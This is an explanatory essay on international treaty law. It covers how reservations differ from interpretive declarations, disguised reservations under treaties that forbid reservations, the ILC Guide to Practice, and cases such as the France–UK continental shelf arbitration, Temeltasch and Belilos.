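# Interpretive declarations and disguised reservations in multilateral treaties

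## Reservations, interpretive declarations and treaties that forbid reservations

When a state joins a multilateral treaty, it often attaches a statement. In a reservation, the state aims to exclude or change part of what the treaty would otherwise require of it. In an interpretive declaration, it aims only to clarify how it reads the text. Some treaties forbid reservations but not interpretive declarations, which gives a state that wants an exception a reason to make a disguised reservation, meaning a reservation worded as an interpretation.

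Suppose a treaty obliges every party to destroy all its stocks of a certain poison within ten years. One state declares on joining that it will keep five tonnes for research, which is a plain reservation. A second state declares that it understands "destroy" to include converting the poison into a harmless compound, which is one of the word's possible meanings. A third declares that it understands "all its stocks" to exclude those held by its army. This is worded as an interpretation, but if it took effect, the army would keep its poison.

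### How a state joins, and how its statements reach the others

The basic rules are in the main treaty about treaties, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in January 1980 and has 119 parties. Negotiators first adopt a text, normally by a two-thirds vote if they are meeting at a conference. Adoption does not commit any state to join. To join, a state must separately express its consent to be bound.

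A state usually becomes a party to a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a practical guide for governments, signature shows an intention to join but does not normally make a state a party. In the meantime, the state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The gap before ratification gives the government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. Even after parliament approves the treaty, the head of state, head of government or foreign minister must sign a formal document, the instrument of ratification, and the state must deposit it. Some treaties use the term "acceptance" or "approval" instead, with the same legal effect. A state that never signed can often accede, which requires only the deposit of an instrument.

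The depositary is the state or organisation that receives these instruments. The negotiating states choose it, usually in the treaty itself. The UN Secretary-General is depositary for more than 550 multilateral treaties, and the Treaty Section of the UN's legal office does the daily work. A depositary must act impartially. ITCILO's *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* describes a largely clerical job of accepting the documents, checking that they meet the formal requirements, and registering the treaty.

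Article 23 of the Vienna Convention requires a state to put a reservation in writing and communicate it to the states that have joined the treaty and those entitled to join. A state that makes a reservation when signing a treaty that still needs ratification must confirm the reservation when it ratifies, and the reservation then counts as made on the date of confirmation.

The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law, set out the detailed procedure in its Guide to Practice, reproduced in full in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011). The author of a reservation sends it to the depositary, which notifies the other states as soon as possible. The notification takes effect for each state only on the day that state receives it, and a deadline for objecting runs from then. The depositary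 examines whether the reservation is in due and proper form. If the depositary and the author disagree about the depositary's role, the depositary refers the question to the other states or, where appropriate, to the competent organ of the organisation concerned. Written interpretive declarations should follow the same procedure, so a foreign ministry may receive both kinds of statement in the same type of notice.

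### The Vienna definition and the bar on prohibited reservations

Article 2(1)(d) of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (printed by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) defines a reservation as a unilateral statement, "however phrased or named", that a state makes when signing, ratifying, accepting, approving or acceding to a treaty. Through this statement, the state "purports to exclude or to modify the legal effect of certain provisions" as they apply to it.

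In the definition, "unilateral" separates a reservation from an amendment, which needs the agreement of others. The list of occasions ties a reservation to the process of joining the treaty. "However phrased or named" means that a state cannot escape the definition by choosing a gentler title. The UN handbook lists "declaration", "understanding" and "interpretative statement" among the titles states use. "Purports" means that a statement is judged by the effect the state is trying to produce, whether or not it succeeds.

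A reservation that a treaty allows operates between pairs of states. Suppose state A makes a reservation to one article. If B accepts it, the article applies between A and B as modified, and either state can rely on the modification. If C objects but does not oppose having the treaty in force with A, the provisions concerned do not apply between A and C to the extent of the reservation. D may refuse treaty relations with A altogether. The full treaty still applies among B, C and D.

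This reciprocity works tolerably for obligations that states exchange, such as the treatment of each other's diplomats, but less well for a disarmament treaty. The Guide recognises that some obligations do not lend themselves to reciprocal treatment, and that the other parties' duties then stay the same. In the hypothetical poison treaty, one state would keep its five tonnes while the others would still have to destroy their stocks. That is one good reason for negotiators to prohibit reservations, though a ban may keep out a few states that would have joined on softer terms.

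Under Article 19 of the Vienna Convention, a state may formulate a reservation unless (a) the treaty prohibits it, (b) the treaty permits only specified reservations and this is not one of them, or (c) in the remaining cases, the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Paragraph (a) gives a no-reservations clause its force. Such a clause can cover the whole treaty, particular provisions, or particular categories of reservation.

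The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires their destruction, has a model clause on reservations. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XXII Reservations* states that "The Articles of this Convention shall not be subject to reservations." The clause bars reservations to the annexes only if they are incompatible with the Convention's "object and purpose".

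So states cannot make reservations to the articles, which contain the main prohibitions, but they can make some to the annexes, which list the controlled chemicals and set out the detailed verification procedures. Even without the second sentence, paragraph (c) of Article 19 would have applied the same test to the annexes. Under the Guide, a reservation fails that test only if it affects an essential element of the treaty, one necessary to its general tenor, in a way that impairs the treaty's reason for existing. A reservation to a rule on monitoring therefore does not fail automatically. A reservation to some minor inspection procedure in an annex could conceivably pass, whereas one that made inspections ineffective would not.

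Article XXII does not mention interpretive declarations at all.

### How the 1968–69 conference left interpretive declarations out

The Vienna Convention also has no rule on interpretive declarations, and the omission was deliberate. Pellet (2010), in *Fifteenth report on reservations to treaties*, traced how it came about. Alain Pellet was the Commission's special rapporteur, the member who prepares its work on a topic. Gerald Fitzmaurice, one of his predecessors on the law of treaties, had written in 1956 that declarations of understanding or interpretation were not reservations unless they implied a variation in the treaty's substantive terms or effect. While the Commission was drafting what became the Vienna Convention, the Japanese and British governments were among those that noticed the lack of any rule on such declarations. Humphrey Waldock, then special rapporteur, answered in 1965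 that the ordinary rules on interpreting treaties governed their effect. He doubted that they needed separate provisions, because the significance of each would depend on the circumstances in which a state made it.

States returned to the question at the Vienna conference of 1968 and 1969, which settled the text of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Hungary proposed widening the definition of a reservation to cover a statement that purported "to exclude, to vary or to interpret" the legal effect of a provision. Australia, Sweden, the United States and the United Kingdom opposed treating interpretive declarations and reservations alike. Waldock, the conference's expert consultant, warned delegates of the dangers of doing so, saying that states usually chose an interpretive declaration to avoid becoming entangled in the rules on reservations.

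The drafting committee dropped the Hungarian text, and the conference put nothing in its place. Had the text been adopted, every clause forbidding reservations would presumably have barred genuine interpretive declarations too, and governments would have had to monitor each other's declarations to avoid accepting them by silence. Mexico's delegate, Sepúlveda Amor, said that such declarations were common and asked for a clear statement of how their legal effects differed from those of reservations. Neither this conference nor a second Vienna conference in 1986, on treaties involving international organisations, provided one.

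### The Guide and its definitions

The International Law Commission took up the subject again in 1993 and appointed Pellet the following year. The Commission's chronology lists seventeen reports from him between 1995 and 2011. Early on, the members agreed to leave the Vienna provisions unchanged and to write guidelines to accompany them. They also sent a questionnaire to governments and international organisations. According to the Commission's *Reservations to Treaties*, 33 states and 26 organisations had replied by July 2011. These replies are a small sample of the world's treaty practice. The Commission adopted the finished Guide in August 2011.

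Guideline 1.1 repeats the Vienna definition of a reservation but extends it slightly, to cover statements by international organisations and statements that a new state makes when it takes over a predecessor's treaties. A second paragraph adds statements aimed at the treaty as a whole "with respect to certain specific aspects", since a state can make an exception without naming any article. The guidelines that follow give examples. A state makes a reservation if it declares that some of the treaty's provisions will not apply to a territory they would otherwise cover. It also makes one if it says, on joining, that it will meet an obligation by a different method that it considers equivalent, which may surprise a government that thinks of itself as fully compliant.

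Guideline 1.2 defines interpretive declarations, which the Vienna conference left undefined. An interpretive declaration is a unilateral statement, however phrased or named, by which a state or organisation "purports to specify or clarify the meaning or scope" of a treaty or of some of its provisions. This definition parallels that of a reservation, but the two statements differ in the legal effect that their author intends. Guideline 1.2 also does not list the occasions for making an interpretive declaration, so a state can make one at any time.

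The Guide is not a treaty, so the weight of its definitions is open to question. The International Law Commission (2011) called it "by no means binding" in its draft introduction and compared it to a toolbox for negotiators and officials. The guidelines vary widely in authority. Some restate customary international law (law that arises from the general practice of states), which every state must follow whether or not it has joined the Vienna Convention. Others restate Vienna rules that bind the Convention's parties but may not bind anyone else. Still others are proposals for what the law should become, or simply advice. Governments had asked the Commission to mark which guidelines were which, but it declined on the ground that the range was too wide and the boundaries too imprecise. States can also agree to set any of the guidelines aside for a particular treaty.

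The Commission asked the UN General Assembly only to take note of the Guide and ensure its widest possible dissemination. The Assembly took note of it in resolution 68/111, adopted without a vote on 16 December 2013. The UN General Assembly's *Reservations to treaties* (2013) includes the full guidelines as an annex. The Assembly did not adopt the Guide as law, but the Vienna Convention has no comparable provisions on interpretive declarations.

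### Why the classification matters

A state faces quite different rules depending on which kind of statement it has made. The table sets out those in the Guide.

| Question | Reservation | Interpretive declaration | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| When may a state make it? | On signing or joining; later only if the treaty allows it or no state that has already joined opposes the delay | At any time, unless the treaty sets fixed times | 2.3, 2.4.4, 2.4.7 |
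| Must it be in writing? | Yes | Preferably | 2.1.1, 2.4.1 |
| If made at signature, does it need confirming on ratification? | Normally yes | No | 2.2.1, 2.4.6 |
| May the state change it later? | It may normally withdraw or narrow it at any time, but widening it counts as making a late reservation | At any time, unless the treaty provides otherwise | 2.3.4, 2.4.8, 2.5.1, 2.5.10 |
| What bars it? | A prohibition in the treaty, a closed list of permitted reservations, or conflict with the treaty's object and purpose | Only a prohibition in the treaty | 3.1, 3.5 |
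| What does another state's silence mean? | Normally acceptance, after twelve months | Not approval | 2.8.2, 2.9.9 |

The Guide applies the rules on reservations to an interpretive declaration if the state makes its consent to the treaty depend on that interpretation.

Under Article 20(5) of the Vienna Convention, a state that raises no objection within twelve months of being notified of a reservation has accepted it. A state that joins the treaty later has at least until the day it joins to object. The treaty can set a different rule. The Commission thought it open to question whether the time limit is customary law, so a state outside the Vienna Convention might be able to argue that the limit does not bind it. Under guideline 3.3.3, acceptance, including by silence, does not make a reservation permissible if the treaty forbids it.

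Unlike silence about a permitted reservation, silence about an interpretive declaration does not count as agreement, and states have no duty to respond. Approval or opposition may be inferred from a state's conduct only in exceptional cases, in light of all the circumstances. The declaring state therefore gains less from silence, but it is free to wait until a dispute or a new technology makes a phrase in the treaty inconvenient, issue its interpretation then, and revise it a few years later.

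The government that wants its army to keep the poison can press for an exception while the treaty is being negotiated. Once the text is closed, if it contains a clause like the first sentence of Article XXII, Article 19(a) bars an open reservation. The government can then stay out and lose the benefits of membership, join and destroy the army's stocks, or join and declare that it "understands" the obligation not to reach the army. The treaty does not forbid interpretive declarations, and such a declaration has no deadline and needs nobody's acceptance. The Guide even starts from a presumption that a statement made under such a clause is not a reservation. If the other governments are busy or would rather avoid a quarrel with a new member, the army keeps its stocks, and the government can cite its declaration when someone complains.

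The motive need not be dishonest. Waldock's remark about states wanting to stay clear of the law on reservations applies equally to a government looking for a way out and to a cautious legal adviser with a sincere reading of the treaty. A treaty text can be vague, and a ministry may want its view on record before it commits itself. The two cases can look much the same from the outside, since both governments will use the word "understands" and neither will say it is seeking an exception.

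Under guideline 3.5.1, a statement that looks like an interpretive declaration but is in fact a reservation must pass the same tests as any other reservation, which it cannot do if the treaty prohibits all reservations. But the guideline applies only after someone has determined what the statement really is, and the government that wrote it has an incentive to keep the wording ambiguous.

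## How the intended legal effect decides what a statement is

Under guideline 1.3 of the Guide, the character of a statement depends on "the legal effect that its author purports to produce". An official who receives a notice from the depositary therefore has to work out what legal effect another government intends, often from two or three lines of text.

### The test, step by step

Guideline 1.3.1 of the Guide, reproduced by the Centre for International Law, gives the method for deciding whether a statement is a reservation or an interpretive declaration. The reader interprets the statement in good faith, gives its words their ordinary meaning, and identifies the author's intention from them in light of the treaty. Under guideline 1.3.2, a statement's phrasing or name is "an indication" of the legal effect its author intends, but other evidence may outweigh it.

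The reader starts with the statement as written, without assuming bad faith, and works out what the state would be free to do if every other party acted on it. The reader then compares this with what the treaty would require if the state had made no statement. If the state is trying to owe less than the treaty requires, the statement is a reservation, even if it does not exclude a whole provision. Under guideline 1.1.1, it is enough that the state aims, on joining, to limit the obligations that the treaty imposes on it. The reader considers the statement's title last, as a reason to be more confident in the result or to check it again.

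Under this test, the declaration that excludes the army's stocks from the poison treaty is a reservation, because the treaty has no exception for armed forces and the state would have to do less than the text requires. The word "understands" is the only sign that the declaration is an interpretation. The declaration that counts conversion into a harmless compound as destruction also gives its state some freedom, but the treaty arguably gave every party that freedom already, which would make the declaration interpretive.

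Much of this method goes back to the Commission's special rapporteur. His *Third report on reservations to treaties* (Pellet, 1998) reviewed the decisions then available and concluded that tribunals consistently gave priority to the text of a statement. One example came from the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. When France joined the Covenant, it stated that Article 27, which protects minorities, "is not applicable" to it. The Committee treated this as a reservation because France plainly intended to exclude the article and could not change that by phrasing the statement as a declaration.

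Pellet wanted the guideline to refer expressly to the Vienna Convention's rules for interpreting treaties. Those rules start from the text but let the reader use drafting history to confirm a meaning or resolve an ambiguity. The final guideline 1.3.1 keeps the language of good faith and ordinary meaning but does not mention drafting history. Drafting history is harder to use for a declaration than for a treaty, because treaty negotiators create a shared record, while a declaration has one author, whose papers may remain unpublished in a ministry. Pellet would not have excluded such papers, but he doubted that officials could consult them regularly or that anyone could expect foreign governments to do so.

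### France's conditions on the continental shelf

Article 6 of the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf sets rules for dividing the seabed between neighbouring states. The states settle their boundary by agreement. If they cannot agree, they use a line equidistant from their baselines, the lines from which each measures its territorial sea, unless "special circumstances" justify another boundary.

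France joined the Convention on the Continental Shelf in June 1965 and attached three conditions to Article 6. Without a specific agreement, it would not accept an equidistance boundary that was calculated from baselines established after 29 April 1958, extended into waters more than 200 metres deep, or lay in areas where, in its opinion, special circumstances existed. It named the Bay of Biscay, the Bay of Granville, and the waters off its coast in the Straits of Dover and the North Sea as such areas. The United Kingdom replied in January 1966 that it was "unable to accept" these reservations.

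When the two governments later took their boundary to arbitration, the British argued that the conditions were either inadmissible or not true reservations. This reversed the usual roles, since the state that wrote the statement called it a reservation, while the state that opposed it called part of it an interpretation.

The argument about the named areas came closest to the line between an interpretive declaration and a reservation. The United Kingdom contended that France had only given advance notice of where it thought special circumstances existed. Article 6 already contained that exception, the United Kingdom argued, so France was invoking the article, even in the Bay of Granville, without changing it. France answered that it had not tried to define "special circumstances" but had, by its own act, excluded the use of equidistance in the areas it listed.

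In *Case Concerning Delimitation of Continental Shelf* (1977), the tribunal agreed with France. It accepted that the condition had elements of interpretation, but France had made its acceptance of the Article 6 regime depend on the other state accepting France's list, "regardless of the validity or otherwise of that designation under Article 6". The tribunal added that the Vienna definition covers statements that change a provision's legal effect for one state without changing its terms.

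Through the condition, France decided for itself that circumstances in the Bay of Granville were special, a question a tribunal would otherwise have decided. The arbitrators could therefore classify the statement without first deciding whether France was right.

The United Kingdom argued that the depth condition was a disguised reservation to Article 1, which defined the shelf. The Convention allowed reservations to any article except the first three, and France had long opposed the part of the definition that let a state's shelf extend into deeper water wherever exploitation was possible. According to the British, France knew that it could not make a reservation to Article 1, so it placed one under Article 6 to discourage its neighbours from claiming deep seabed. The tribunal did not inquire into this. "Whatever the motive which inspired it", the condition was worded to operate only when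 someone drew a boundary by equidistance, which Article 6 governs. The definition of a reservation thus concerns only the effect a government wants, not its reason for wanting it.

The British argued that if France's baseline condition guarded against any new baseline, lawful or not, it was really a reservation to the general law on baselines. If it guarded only against unlawful ones, they said, it added nothing and was a mere interpretation. The tribunal held that the condition concerned the use of baselines in drawing a continental shelf boundary and was a true reservation to Article 6.

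The award is the most careful of the early decisions on classification, but the classification made little difference to the outcome. The tribunal observed that Article 6 and customary law led to much the same boundary. The United Kingdom also conceded that France could plead special circumstances whether or not it had made a reservation about them. Both governments accepted the Vienna definition as correct, so it was not tested.

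### Temeltasch and the interpreter's bill

What was then Article 64 of the European Convention on Human Rights allowed a state to make a reservation to a particular provision only if an existing law conflicted with that provision. The reservation could not be "of a general character" and had to include a brief statement of the law. When Switzerland ratified the Convention in November 1974, its instrument of ratification contained both reservations and interpretive declarations. Two of the declarations later came before the Convention's supervisory bodies in Strasbourg.

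Article 6(3)(e) of the Convention entitles an accused person who does not understand the language of the court to a free interpreter. Switzerland declared that it interpreted this guarantee "as not permanently absolving the beneficiary from payment of the resulting costs". On that reading, the state may charge the accused for the interpreter after the trial. In 1978, the European Court of Human Rights rejected the same reading in *Luedicke, Belkacem and Koç*, holding that a state could not claim the costs back.

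That year, the Swiss authorities arrested Alparslan Temeltasch, a Dutch citizen of Turkish origin, after finding drugs in his car. The trial court acquitted him but ordered him to pay 500 francs in costs, part of which was for interpretation. He complained to the European Commission of Human Rights (here the Strasbourg Commission, to distinguish it from the International Law Commission). Switzerland now needed its "interpretive declaration" to be a reservation, because otherwise the *Luedicke* ruling applied to it in full.

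*Die auslegende Erklärung der Schweiz zu Art. 6 Abs. 3 lit. e* (Kühner, 1983) reproduces the Strasbourg Commission's opinion with a commentary. The Commission started from the Vienna definition of a reservation, which it regarded as essentially a statement of customary law. It held that a declaration counts as a reservation, whatever its name, if the state presents it as a condition of its consent and intends it to exclude or alter the legal effect of a provision. The Commission therefore had to determine what Switzerland had intended.

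The Strasbourg Commission thought the wording alone showed that Switzerland meant to stop anyone from invoking a right to wholly free interpreting against it. The Commission then turned to the parliamentary papers. These were extensive because the Swiss parliament must approve the more important treaties before the government ratifies them, as Wildhaber (1991) explains in *Parliamentary Participation in Treaty-Making, Report on Swiss Law*. The government had known since 1968 that many cantonal codes, and federal criminal procedure, let courts charge a convicted person with all the costs of a case. In 1974, it proposed the declaration "in order to avoid any possible dispute". The Commission found against Temeltasch, concluding by nine votes to two, with one abstention, that the declaration had the effects of a valid reservation even though Switzerland had left out the required statement of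 its law.

The parliamentary record was more mixed than this conclusion suggests. Hefti, reporting to the upper chamber for its foreign affairs committee, had said that interpretive declarations must be treated like reservations. But Graber, a member of the government, had told the lower chamber that Switzerland would make reservations where its law was incompatible with the Convention and interpretive declarations on questions of interpretation. Graber, at least, seems to have thought that the two labels meant different things. The opinion quotes both men but does not reconcile their statements. Temeltasch apparently did not contest the classification either. He objected that the declaration lacked a statement of law, so the Strasbourg Commission heard no real argument that it was only an interpretive declaration, as its title suggested.

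Kühner plausibly explained why Switzerland called its statement an interpretive declaration. In 1974, there was no case law on whether the Swiss practice complied with the Convention. If it did, a formal reservation was unnecessary, and if it did not, Switzerland wanted protection. The government was unsure, so it chose the softer form. The choice is understandable, but it also means that Switzerland was offering a reading it half expected to be rejected and wanted to keep its practice anyway.

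### Belilos and the Lausanne demonstration

*Belilos v Switzerland*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1988, began with a 200-franc fine. The Lausanne Police Board, a municipal body, imposed it in 1981 on Marlène Belilos, a student, for joining a march that had no permit. She denied having been there, and her former husband testified that they had been in a café at the time. The Board believed the police but reduced the fine to 120 francs. The higher courts could review how the Board applied the law but could not fully re-examine the facts, so no independent court decided for itself whether Belilos had been at the march.

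Article 6(1) of the Convention entitles everyone to a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. Switzerland relied on another of its 1974 declarations, which interpreted the fair-trial guarantee, in both civil and criminal matters, as ensuring only "ultimate control by the judiciary" over the acts or decisions of public authorities. On that reading, it was enough for a court to review the Board's decisions on points of law.

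This time, the Strasbourg Commission treated Switzerland's statement on Article 6(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights as an interpretive declaration, as it was labelled. According to Oeter (1988), in *Die auslegende Erklärung der Schweiz zu Art. 6 Abs. 1 EMRK*, the Commission reasoned that an interpretive declaration could count as a reservation only in exceptional cases, and that Switzerland's was too indefinite to qualify.

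The Court instead held, in a passage that Pellet quotes, that "one must look behind the title given to it" to the substance of a declaration. It found that the French text was not altogether clear but could be a reservation, and it examined the drafting history to establish the drafters' original intention. That history favoured a reservation. Oeter recounts that officials first conceived the statement as a reservation and renamed it only in the last stage of domestic approval, apparently in large part because of Swiss politics. Switzerland's lawyers also told the Court that the government had meant to limit the extent of the guarantee. Pellet notes that the Swiss representative referred to debates inside the government but then pleaded confidentiality, so some of the evidence was not open to inspection.

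Even so, the Court never expressly held that the declaration was a reservation, and Oeter described the Court's wording as cryptic. The Court tested the declaration against the conditions for reservations in Article 64, found it invalid, and held that Switzerland remained bound by the Convention.

The Court found the declaration invalid on two grounds. The first was that its wording was too vague to show which kinds of dispute it covered, or whether "ultimate control by the judiciary" extended to the facts of a case. Switzerland pointed to its drafting history to show what it had meant, but the Court replied that these materials "cannot obscure the objective reality of the actual wording". The second ground was that Switzerland had again failed to include a brief statement of the laws concerned.

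The Court used the Swiss government's papers to decide what kind of statement it had before it, but refused to use them to decide how far the statement went. This was hard on Switzerland but defensible. A government's papers are fairly convincing evidence that it wanted an exception, because it might have preferred to hide that. They are less convincing when the same government uses them, fourteen years later, to make a loosely worded exception precise. Three weeks after the judgment, Switzerland issued a new text that applied only to civil matters and defined "ultimate control by the judiciary" as control limited to the application of the law. Oeter doubted that a state could repair an invalid declaration in this way.

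In a short separate opinion in *Case of Belilos v. Switzerland* (Pinheiro Farinha and De Meyer, 1988), Judge Pinheiro Farinha agreed with the result but would not accept that the declaration could be a reservation. Switzerland had deposited reservations and declarations on the same day, in a single instrument. He did not think it had wanted to give both the same weight, and concluded that it "did two different things".

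A government that uses both labels in one document presumably knows the difference, and Pellet thought that a title deserves particular weight in that situation. This is usually a strong argument, but the drafting history weakens it in *Belilos*. Officials moved the statement from one heading to the other for domestic political reasons, so the heading reveals little about the legal effect they wanted.

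The history does not answer the fairness argument behind the objection. Because the Swiss statement was labelled an interpretation, other governments had less reason to object to it. In *Temeltasch*, Switzerland even argued that their failure to object to its declaration on interpreters implied consent. If tribunals accepted that argument, a state could file an exception as an interpretation and then treat other states' silence as consent.

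### When the treaty's meaning is itself in dispute

In each of the three decisions, a state wanted its own statement to have the effect of a reservation. None involved a government insisting that it was only interpreting a treaty that forbade all reservations. In such a case, the difficult step is comparing the statement with the treaty. Whether the statement reduces an obligation depends on what the obligation is, and the states may disagree about exactly that. Another state that reads the treaty differently will see an exception in what the government sincerely considers a clarification.

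The text of the poison treaty allows the reading about conversion but not the one about the army. Another state might adopt a reading somewhere between the two, declaring that "stocks" excludes old shells buried on former battlefields. Its lawyers sincerely believe this, but years later a tribunal studies the negotiating record and holds that the term includes buried shells.

The statement about conversion is an interpretive declaration on almost any view, but the one about buried shells is harder to classify. The legal writer Horn argued that when a tribunal rejects an interpretation, it thereby establishes that the statement was a reservation. Pellet called this an artificial complication. The statement was an interpretation when the state made it and remains one after the tribunal shows it to be wrong. The effect of a wrong interpretation is a separate question.

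Practical considerations favour Pellet. States have to know which rules apply to a notice on the day it arrives. If a judgment could turn a declaration into a reservation twenty years later, governments that had sensibly ignored it would have missed a twelve-month deadline for objecting. Under a treaty that forbids reservations, a state that had given an honest legal opinion would have done something prohibited.

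But Pellet's own test makes this conclusion hard to reach. In the same report, he said the real criterion is the result. A declaration is a reservation if carrying it out would change the treaty's legal effect, compared with applying the treaty normally. Carrying out the declaration about buried shells would leave them in the ground, although the treaty, correctly read, requires their destruction. By that criterion the declaration is a reservation, as Horn thought. Avoiding Horn's conclusion requires giving some weight to what the declaration's author was trying to do.

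Past decisions do not settle how much a state's intention counts. The 1977 tribunal classified the French conditions from the natural meaning of the words, while the Strasbourg bodies openly looked for what the Swiss drafters had wanted. Pellet mentioned the tribunal's remark about the "respective intentions" of France and the United Kingdom, apparently as support for a test of intention, but that remark concerned whether the Convention was in force between them at all.

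The best argument for looking to the author's actual state of mind is based on consent. A reservation limits what a state agrees to, and a state that sincerely believes it is accepting the whole treaty has not asked for a limit. A statement also has only one author, so no second party's understanding has to match. Chow, in *Reservations as Unilateral Acts*, highlights the International Law Commission's argument that reservations are unilateral acts and that some of the rules on such acts should govern them. The drafting of guideline 1.3 also gives mild support to this view. An earlier Commission draft referred to the legal effect that the statement "purports to produce", while the final text refers to the effect that "its author" purports to produce.

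However, other governments receive only the words of the declaration. Kühner argued that the declaring state alone controls the wording and should therefore bear the consequences of any lack of clarity. If its private intention prevailed over the text, it could define its obligations as it liked, since nobody else can reliably know that intention. He doubted that tribunals should use parliamentary debates unless the state had drawn the other parties' attention to them. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had made a similar point in a 1983 opinion that Pellet quotes, warning against making a state "the sole arbiter of the extent of its international obligations".

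A test based only on belief also gives strange results. Suppose two governments file identical declarations that "all its stocks" excludes the army's. One government's legal adviser believes this reading, and the other's does not. Under the test, only the second government has made a reservation, although both armies keep the same poison under the same wording. A government would also be making a reservation if it declared that conversion was enough while privately thinking the treaty required incineration, even if every other party had always thought conversion was enough.

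Guideline 1.3.1 is probably best read as a compromise. The author's intention decides what the statement is, but the reader looks for that intention in the statement, read with the treaty. "Purports" then refers to the aim that a reasonable reader would attribute to the author. That reader does not need to know the treaty's correct meaning, only the range of meanings it could reasonably bear when the state made its statement. The reading on conversion falls within that range. So does the reading on buried shells, if it took a study of the negotiating record to rule it out. In that case, the later judgment makes the declaration wrong but does not make it a reservation. The reading on the army's stocks falls outside the range, and other governments may infer that the state wants an exception, whatever its legal adviser believes. Lawyers will still disagree about where the range ends, but that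 is a narrower dispute than one about the treaty's correct meaning.

The Strasbourg cases do not fully fit this reading. In 1974, the Swiss view of a fair trial was at least arguable. It followed an argument that Fawcett, a member of the Strasbourg Commission, had made for the minority in an earlier case, and the Court did not hold until 1983 that Article 6(1) requires a tribunal to determine the facts as well as the law. Judged by the meanings open at the time, the declaration was an interpretation, as Judge Pinheiro Farinha thought. However, Switzerland apparently wanted to keep its existing procedures even if its view turned out to be wrong, which is evidence against treating the declaration as an interpretation.

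The 1977 tribunal had relied on the same feature in the French condition about named areas. A state that is only interpreting a treaty accepts that a tribunal may correct its reading. If it insists on the result whether or not its reading is right, it has gone beyond interpretation, however reasonable the reading. France had written that insistence into its statement, where the United Kingdom could see it and respond. Switzerland's insistence was mostly in its parliamentary papers, and a foreign ministry reading the 1974 notice could hardly have found it.

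## Declarations that make consent depend on one reading of the treaty

Some governments openly insist on one reading of a treaty, whether or not that reading is correct. Suppose the state that wants to convert its poison into a harmless compound adds to its declaration that it does not consent to the treaty if "destroy" does not include conversion. Its reading is still one of the word's possible meanings, but the other parties no longer know whether the state has joined, because that depends on what the word means.

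The Guide calls such a statement a conditional interpretive declaration. Guideline 1.4, as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, defines it as a statement by which a state, on signing or joining, "subjects its consent to be bound by the treaty to a specific interpretation". The guideline's second paragraph makes these declarations "subject to the rules applicable to reservations". As a result, the state must normally make the declaration by the time it joins, other states' silence can count as acceptance, and a treaty that forbids reservations also forbids the declaration.

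### McRae's two kinds of declaration

The distinction comes largely from a 1978 article by Donald McRae, a Canadian international lawyer, in the *British Year Book of International Law*. In a "mere interpretative declaration", a state gives its view of what the treaty means and accepts that a tribunal may disagree. In a "qualified interpretative declaration", the state rules out any other interpretation in advance. McRae concluded that the second kind must count as a reservation. According to Pellet, the Strasbourg Commission deliberately adopted McRae's position in *Temeltasch*. Pellet adopted the distinction himself in 1998 but replaced "qualified" with "conditional". He also thought that McRae had placed too much weight on the prospect of a future judgment, which is a fair criticism because many treaty disputes never reach a court.

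A state can make the condition explicit with a phrase such as "subject to the condition", which the United States used in a statement about chemical samples. In most declarations, the state says only that it "understands" or "considers" something. Pellet was willing to infer a condition from categorical wording, but some of his examples are doubtful. In one, Israel declared that the 1979 convention against hostage-taking requires states to prosecute or extradite every hostage-taker "without any exception whatsoever". The wording is emphatic, but it does not mention Israel's consent to the convention, and a government can hold a firm view of a treaty while accepting the risk that it is wrong.

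Other parties sometimes ask a state whether its declaration is a reservation. In the late 1950s, India attached a declaration to its ratification of the convention that set up what is now the International Maritime Organization. France objected that India was claiming a right to interpret the convention alone. West Germany feared that India might later take measures contrary to the convention. The organisation's assembly let India take part without voting until members had settled the matter. India then explained at the United Nations that it had made a declaration of policy, not a reservation. In March 1960, the organisation's council accepted India as a member, noting that the declaration had no legal effect on the convention's interpretation. Cambodia faced similar questions about its declaration. In 1962, it answered that the first part was political but the third paragraph was a reservation.

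These exchanges gave the other members a clear answer while the declaring states were still available to provide one. To give that answer, India gave up any legal benefit from its declaration. Pellet thought this went too far, because even an unconditional interpretive declaration can have some effect on how others read a treaty.

### Why the rules on reservations apply to a reading that may be right

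In a 2009 report to the International Law Commission, Pellet wrote that the status of a conditional declaration depends on whether the state's reading of the treaty is correct. If it is, the condition has no effect and the declaration is an ordinary interpretation. If it is not, the state has agreed only to a treaty that differs from the one the others joined, as a reserving state does. Nobody can tell which case applies until the parties agree on the meaning or a competent body decides it. Pellet described the declaration as being in a "legal vacuum" in the meantime, and that could last as long as the treaty.

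The other parties can safely ignore an ordinary interpretive declaration, because its author is a party whatever they think of it. A conditional declaration leaves its author's membership in doubt, so they cannot leave the question open for long. For this reason, Pellet argued in a 2008 report to the International Law Commission that reactions to conditional declarations needed a stricter procedure, including a deadline and a presumption of acceptance, both of which the rules on reservations already provided.

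The rules on reservations do not fit conditional interpretive declarations perfectly. A state that objects to a reservation can usually keep the rest of the treaty in force with the reserving state. Rejecting a conditional declaration only refuses the condition, and the declaring state must then decide what to do. For this reason, Pellet hesitated to call such a rejection an "objection".

Applying the stricter rules does little harm to a state whose reading is right. If a state makes a conditional declaration to a treaty that forbids reservations, the declaration is impermissible, but the state still gets what it wanted if the other parties or a tribunal later adopt its reading. The prohibition matters only if they do not adopt it, and then the state is asking for an exception that the treaty does not allow.

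A government that doubts its reading can be more candid and file a reservation instead of a declaration, if the treaty permits reservations. The Netherlands did this when it joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Some of its points were partly interpretive, but it filed them all as reservations, explaining that declarations might leave doubt about whether the Covenant's text allowed its readings.

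### Whether this is a separate category

At first, Pellet accepted McRae's distinction but not his conclusion. In 1998, Pellet argued that a conditional declaration is meant to impose an interpretation on a provision, not to exclude or modify its legal effect. He saw "a tremendous difference between application and interpretation". The International Law Commission gave conditional declarations their own definition and began drafting separate guidelines for them, which largely repeated the ones on reservations. By 2008, some members doubted that the category was needed, while others thought it too early to merge it with reservations.

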